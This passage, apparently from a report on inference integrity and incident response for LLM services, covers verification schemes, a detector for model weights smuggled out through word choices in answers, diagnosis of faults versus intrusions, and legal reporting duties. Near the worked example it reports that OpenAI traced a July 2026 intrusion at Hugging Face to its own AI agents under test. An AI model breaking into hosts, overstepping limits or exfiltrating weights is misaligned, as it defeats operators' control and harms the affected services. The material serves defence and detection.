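The auditor doesn't need to check many requests. If a provider cheats on a share $\alpha$ of them, and an audit recognises a share $d$ of the false answers with no false alarms, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of detection is

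$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}.$$

Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and is checked by audits that recognise only 1% of false answers. Detecting the cheating would take about 3,000 audits. Even at 15 minutes per proof, that is 750 hours of computing, which is little for a service that answers billions of requests. In their trials, the overhead was about 1% of the service's capacity.

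Guo and colleagues base these numbers on the assumption that the provider wants to save money and therefore cheats on at least 10% of requests. If an intruder altered 0.1% of requests, the number of audits needed would rise to about 300,000. The audits, like a customer's own tests, would also miss an intruder who altered only one accomplice's refunds.

The table compares the methods. The overhead for TOPLOC comes from Liu's comparison rather than from its developers.

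| Method | What a successful check shows | What the verifier needs | Reported cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The answer is consistent with the model | The weights and a GPU | About 8% | Models of 8 billion parameters and more |
| Liu's committed features | The committed record resembles the promised model's | A public set of reference features | At most 2.1% with 32 requests at once | 1.7 to 9 billion parameters |
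| TensorCommitments | Selected activations match the commitment | A trusted setup, but no GPU | 0.97% for the provider, 0.12% for the verifier | LLaMA 2 |
| IMMACULATE | The provider doesn't cheat on a large share of requests | Audits that look like ordinary requests | About 1% | Several types of open model |
| zkLLM | The computation was correct | The provider's commitment to the model | Up to 15 minutes per proof | Up to 13 billion parameters |

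The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and hardware. IMMACULATE's figure is low partly because the system proves only a sample of the answers.

### Why customers can't adopt these protections alone

All these methods require the provider to do something, such as install special processors or record activations, so a customer can't deploy them by changing only its own software. Zhou and colleagues found no exception among the cryptographic and hardware protections in their survey. The two people classifying the studies agreed less on whether a customer can deploy a defence alone than on most other questions. The overall finding is still convincing, because a customer can't measure a program on a machine it has no access to.

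AEGIS needs nothing from the model provider, but whoever runs the gateway has to install it. If the shop runs its own gateway on a rented machine, it can do this alone and protect its messages from an intruder on that machine. If it buys access from a reseller, it needs the reseller's agreement.

Customers also have little legal leverage. Zhou and colleagues checked their security goals against seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none of the groups covers service integrity from the customer's side. A large customer can require attestation or audits in its contract, but a small one may have to choose a provider that already offers them or run an open model itself.

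An honest provider has its own reason to adopt such checks, since an intruder on its serving hosts threatens its business as well as its customers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a system to detect an intruder who steals a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, choosing certain words to encode the data. A verification server that the intruder doesn't control replays the answers and checks for words the model was unlikely to generate.

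In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and its answers amount to 1,000 gigabytes a day, an intruder who could use all the traffic would need one day to steal the weights. At 0.5%, it would take 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in its list of results, a large difference for a busy service.

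The same server could catch an intruder who changes refund amounts on the serving host. But like the shop's own replays, it has to start from the customer's original request, not from a prompt that the compromised host prepared.

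## How does an operator tell an intrusion from a faulty model or an ordinary bug, and what comes next?

Ordinary faults can produce nearly every symptom of an intrusion. An operator who mistakes one for the other may shut down a healthy service or leave an intruder in place.

### Accidents that look like tampering

A caching fault in LiteLLM in July 2026 looked like theft. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. According to LiteLLM, reading a token from Claude's cache costs a tenth of the normal price, and writing one costs at least 1.25 times as much as normal. The provider can reuse cached text only up to the point where a new request first differs from the earlier one.

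Claude Code sometimes adds instructions in the middle of a conversation. LiteLLM 1.91.0, released on 4 July, moved these to the front when it passed requests to Amazon's Bedrock service. This changed the beginning of the request about every three turns, so Bedrock had to process the conversation again. For the customers who reported the fault, the share of text from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Their daily spending doubled or tripled, although the answers were correct.

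A stolen key could have produced the same bill, but simple arithmetic points to the cache. If the provider writes everything it can't read from the cache at 1.25 times the normal price, the average price of an input token before the fault and at a 45% hit rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1.25 \approx 0.22 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 1.25 \approx 0.73.$$

Input would therefore cost about 3.4 times as much. The price of the model's output didn't change, so a doubled or tripled total is about what the fault would cause. A thief would also have added requests, but these customers' usage had stayed the same. One customer noticed the rise on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM found the cause the same day. The timing alone wouldn't have ruled out an attack, since the malicious LiteLLM versions also arrived as ordinary updates.

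Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. An attack on selected customers could have produced the same complaints.

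The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally made nonsensical tokens likely, such as a Thai word in an English answer. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code for a chip, and it sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. This failure depended on how many requests the server was processing together and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

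Anthropic had a comparable episode in spring 2026, but in the Claude Code application rather than on the servers that run the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had made earlier changes. On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance as a result. An intruder in a gateway could have made all three changes without touching the weights.

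Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. When a provider can't quickly explain a fault, users may suspect something worse.

Error messages can also mislead. In February 2026 some LiteLLM customers saw a warning that encrypted content "could not be verified". LiteLLM traced this to its own router, which had sent follow-up requests to a different account from the one that encrypted the content. In another case, a configuration change overloaded a shared system at OpenAI, which then rejected valid requests from its coding agent with a rate-limit error. A customer would see the same error if a thief used up a stolen key's allowance.

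| What people noticed | What an intruder could have done | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending doubled or tripled | Used a stolen key | A gateway update broke the cache |
| Foreign words in English answers | Changed the weights or decoding settings | Engineers had misconfigured some servers |
| A forgetful coding agent | Removed text from requests | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning |
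| Encrypted content failed its check | Altered the content | The router chose the wrong account |
| Valid requests exceeded their limit | Used up the allowance | A configuration change overloaded a shared system |

### Save the request and replay it

The procedure below is for an operator whose main evidence is a series of bad answers. An operator who has already found an unauthorized program on the host should isolate the machine first.

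The operator begins by saving everything that could have affected the answer. This includes the request as the application sent it, the finished prompt as the engine received it, the tool descriptions, the decoding settings and the raw response. The operator also records the time, the host and the versions of the model and software. All of this should be saved before anyone restarts the engine, because a restart can erase a change that exists only in memory.

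Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its 2025 investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. In 2026, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had complete records to work from. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match those it describes.

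The operator then replays the saved request on a clean host, using the approved system prompt and settings, and weights whose hash matches the publisher's. The host should record tool calls without carrying them out, or the test will issue real refunds. Replaying both versions of the request helps locate the fault.

| Request from the application | Finished prompt from the engine | Where to look next |
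|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | Normal answers | The original host, its weights, or the route back to the application |
| Normal answers | Bad answers | The gateway, stored instructions, template or settings |
| Bad answers | Bad answers | The model, or the text that the customer or a document supplied |

An intruder who controls the original host can falsify the finished prompt, so the application's copy is the more trustworthy one.

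One replay isn't enough, because models sample their answers. Suppose the shop's assistant has been approving 30% of a certain kind of refund request. If the model were responsible, the chance of seeing no approvals in 20 replays would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. Twenty normal answers would be strong evidence that the model isn't the cause. Testing for a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would take thousands of replays.

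The clean host must also match what customers use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce the deletion bug. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public.

### Compare the configuration

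Next, the operator hashes every file that can affect an answer and compares the hashes with those recorded at the last approved release. These files should include the weights, the chat template, the system prompt, the default settings, the gateway's table of model names and the installed packages. Reading the disk from another machine is safer, since an intruder could make the suspect host report the expected hashes.

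A mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether the change was malicious. The operator has to find out who made it and whether anyone approved it. Anthropic had approved both the lower reasoning effort and the new length limit, so a comparison with its records would have shown two authorised changes. The comparison would still have helped, because engineers could have tested whether either change explained the complaints. In 2025 Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' reports with its recent changes, and at first it didn't link a jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

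Matching hashes don't rule out the host as the cause either. The compiler bug could occur even when every file matches its approved version. The hashes will also match if the operator installed a poisoned release and then recorded its hash.

The operator also needs to know what state each host was in before a suspected change. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically because too many machines had restarted badly. A known hardware fault had left those machines stuck for hours before the update reached them, but the update seemed to be the cause. Vashishtha's team changed the check that stopped the update so that it excluded machines that were already unhealthy.

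A daily test can provide such a baseline for answers. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that tests Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code, with a second model as a control. If both models' scores fell together, the software they share would be a more likely cause than either model's weights. LiveNerf fixes the reasoning effort, so it couldn't have detected a change in the default effort like the one in March.

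### Look at all the failures together

An operator who sees one strange failure may suspect an attack, but a hundred of them would suggest a faulty machine. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a system that ChatGPT uses to search data. Functions in the program finished normally and then jumped to addresses that contained no code. Attackers often hijack programs by changing where a function returns, so a defender could have taken these crashes for failed attacks, although Bronson doesn't discuss that possibility.

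OpenAI's engineers first studied a few crashes in detail and found no explanation that fitted them all. With ChatGPT's help, they then wrote a script to classify every crash recorded in the previous year, and found two separate groups. One came from a single region, had a clear starting date and never involved machines that had been running for a long time. The engineers traced it to one physical host whose processor produced errors. Several weeks of stress testing on that host failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once they removed it from service.

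The other group came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library, GNU libunwind. A crash required a signal from the operating system to arrive within about $10^{-10}$ seconds, while signals arrived every $10^{-2}$ seconds. Each time the program handled an error, the chance of a crash was therefore about $10^{-8}$. But one overloaded machine could handle $10^4$ errors a second, so it would crash on average every

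$$\frac{1}{10^{-8} \times 10^{4}} = 10^4 \text{ seconds},$$

which is just under three hours. An innocent explanation that seems far too unlikely for one request may be almost inevitable on a busy service.

For the shop, this means sorting the bad answers by host, software version, customer account and time. Failures on only one host suggest a hardware fault or an intruder on that machine. If the only affected account keeps receiving money, fraud becomes much more likely.

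### Look for an intruder

The operator can now search the logs for signs such as new administrators, unexpected programs and connections to unfamiliar addresses. A sign is useful only if an intrusion produces it much more often than an ordinary fault does. Exhausted memory is weak evidence, because both the malware of March 2026 and LiteLLM's logging bug in September caused it. An unexplained outbound connection from a serving host is much stronger evidence, because few bugs would make the software connect to an unfamiliar address.

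Failures that return after a repair can come from an ordinary bug, even though they may look like the work of an intruder who still has access. OpenAI once restored its services by undoing a faulty configuration update, but a separate bug in its deployment system then contributed to a second round of failures.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's assistant starts approving refunds that break the shop's rules. Before running any tests, the operator estimates a 30% chance of a faulty model, a 65% chance of an ordinary bug and a 5% chance of an intrusion. These numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would base them on past incidents.

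Bayes' rule shows how to revise them. If $P(H)$ is the probability of a cause $H$ before a test and $P(E \mid H)$ is the chance that this cause would produce the result $E$, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\sum_{K} P(K)\,P(E \mid K)},$$

where the sum covers all three causes.

The operator replays the requests on a clean host and gets normal answers. The probability of this result is 10% for a faulty model and 95% for either a bug or an intruder on the original host. The operator then finds an outbound connection that nobody can explain. The probability of finding one is 50% for an intrusion and 1% for a faulty model or an ordinary bug.

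| | Faulty model | Ordinary bug | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Chance of a normal replay | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability after the replay | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| Chance of the unexplained connection | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Probability after finding the connection | 1% | 20% | 79% |

For intrusion, the replay gives

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.65 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0475}{0.695} \approx 7\%.$$

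The replay almost rules out a faulty model, but it can't distinguish a bug from an intrusion, because moving to a clean host removes both. A bug was 13 times as likely as an intrusion before the replay and still is afterwards. The probability of an intrusion rises from 5% to 7% only because a faulty model is now less likely. The connection distinguishes an intrusion from a bug because it is 50 times as likely under an intrusion.

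That last ratio depends on how well the operator knows the host. If unexplained connections turned up in 5% of cases without an intruder, the final probability of intrusion would be about 42% instead of 79%. The calculation also assumes that, for each cause, the result of the replay doesn't affect the chance of finding a connection. Finding no connection would only lower the probability of intrusion from 7% to about 4%, because half of the intrusions in this example leave no such trace.

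An operator can act before the probability of an intrusion reaches 79%. Suppose taking the host offline costs 2,000 euros and leaving an intruder there for another day costs 100,000. At 7%, the expected loss from waiting a day is 7,000 euros, so it already makes sense to move customers to another host while the investigation continues.

The table lists the three causes separately, but they can occur together. OpenAI concluded that the intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a group of its own AI agents under test, which would make the incident both a model failure and a host compromise. A bug can also let an intruder in, so an operator who finds either one still has reason to look for the other.

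### Isolate the host and keep the evidence

Once an intrusion seems likely enough to act on, the operator should cut the host's network connections but leave it running. Shutting it down would erase its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and encryption keys. A firewall rule that blocks all traffic except the investigators' is usually enough. The operator should also suspend refunds and other automatic actions, and isolate any other machines that run the same software image or use the same credentials.

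The investigators then copy the memory, the disk and the logs to a separate account that the compromised credentials can't open. They record a hash of each copy so they can later show that nobody altered it. They also collect the gateway's database and the provider's billing records.

Automatic restarts can destroy this evidence. LiteLLM reports that in April 2026, Kubernetes killed and restarted gateways that had stopped responding while their database was unreachable. That was an accident, but the same feature would remove an intruder's program from memory before anyone could copy it. Operators should switch off automatic restarts for a machine under investigation.

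Replacing machines often creates a similar problem by making failures harder to trace to a particular host. Partly for this reason, OpenAI began reusing most virtual machines instead of replacing them after it found its faulty processor. An operator who prefers disposable machines can keep much of the benefit of reuse by saving each machine's logs and crash records elsewhere.

### Cancel every reachable secret together

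The operator lists every secret on the compromised host, along with any other secrets those could give access to, and has to revoke them all at the same time. Trivy's maintainers replaced theirs over several days, which could have let the intruder copy the new ones. LiteLLM left a single key valid after a leak and was harmed as a result months later.

The operator should create the new secrets on a clean machine and never install them on the compromised host. If the operator can't switch everything at once, canceling the old secrets first and accepting a short outage is safer. The operator should also end open sessions, because some services keep users logged in after a password change. To check the work, the operator can try each old secret and confirm that the service rejects it.

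### Rebuild from verified sources

Building a new host is safer than cleaning an infected one, because the operator can't be sure of having found every change. The operator should get the weights from the publisher and check them against a hash, and install a software version that predates the attack or that outsiders have since examined. Configuration files have to be read before they are copied, since a forwarding rule or altered refund limit would otherwise move to the new host. Backups made after the break-in may contain the same changes.

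The new host should pass the same replay tests as the clean one before it serves customers, and traffic should move to it gradually. Repairs can cause new faults. In 2025 Anthropic removed an old workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding.

### Date the affected period

The affected period begins with the intruder's first possible access, which may be long before anyone noticed a bad answer. Suppose a shop installed a vulnerable gateway on 2 June, the first strange connection occurred on 9 June, and a customer reported a false refund on 20 June. The intruder was probably present by 9 June. If the logs from 2 to 9 June are incomplete, the operator should treat 2 June as the start.

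The period ends when the intruder loses all access, which may be after the host is isolated if a stolen key still works. The operator may have to revise the start and end dates during the investigation, just as LiteLLM had to revise its explanation of the October attack.

Operators also need to know when an ordinary bug started. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025, but the company didn't open an investigation until late August. Anyone reviewing work that relied on Claude's answers would have had to go back several weeks before the day the fault was at its worst.

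### Re-examine the answers and actions

Rebuilding the host stops new damage but doesn't undo the answers already sent to customers or the payments already made. The review should start with the system's actions, because they can continue to cause harm and the shop has other records to check them against. The shop can compare every refund from the affected period with the order and the bank statement. For a coding agent, developers have to inspect the changes it made, the packages it installed and any software released since then that includes either.

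Stored output from the compromised host can keep causing harm after the host is replaced. The assistant may have saved false statements in its memory, added them to a document collection or cached them for other customers. If the shop trained a model on its conversations, altered answers may have entered the training data too. The operator should remove or quarantine this material before the new host reads it.

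If there are too many ordinary answers to check individually, reviewers can check a random sample. If they find no altered answers in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the answers were altered. Out of 40,000 answers, up to about 400 could still be altered, so the sample helps estimate the scale of the damage but can't show that a particular customer was unaffected.

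Random sampling is also inefficient when failures cluster. Roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the 2025 routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too. So when reviewers find one bad answer, they should read the rest of that customer's conversations next. Customers who may have acted on a false answer need a correction that identifies it, because they can't tell from a general notice about a security incident which advice to ignore.

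### Reporting duties

The law may require a report before the operator has finished the diagnosis. Three EU laws set the main deadlines that could apply to a European shop and its suppliers, and companies listed in the United States have a further duty.

| Legal text | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible |
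| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Many medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | A significant incident | An early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | An early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours, with a final report later |
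| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does |

The GDPR is the law most likely to affect the shop, because its conversations contain names and addresses. If the shop rents its gateway, the gateway company must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay, and the shop reports it to the data protection authority. The shop must also tell its customers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

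This duty can apply even when the cause is innocent, because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss, alteration and disclosure as well as unlawful acts. A logging bug that shows customers' messages to the wrong people can therefore require a report. An intruder who only mines cryptocurrency may not have caused a personal data breach.

Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. "Reasonably certain" has no fixed probability, and an organisation can't postpone the deadline by declining to investigate. The shop may send an incomplete first report and supply the rest later. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it needn't report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and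 requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so operators should check which version is in force.

NIS2 makes even more allowance for uncertainty. The early warning must state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious cause, even if it has no proof yet. An ordinary online shop may fall outside NIS2, but its cloud provider is probably covered. NIS2 is a directive, so each country's own legislation sets the exact rules.

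The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026. They concern the companies that make engines, gateways and plugins more than the companies that use them. The Act counts an incident as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, so an intrusion into a release pipeline can qualify even before customers suffer any loss. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the incident and how to protect themselves.

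AI-specific laws add few duties for an incident like the shop's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights count as such an incident only if they result in death or bodily injury. A hijacked gateway that paid out false refunds would not meet that condition, so the shop's duties would come from data protection law and its contracts.
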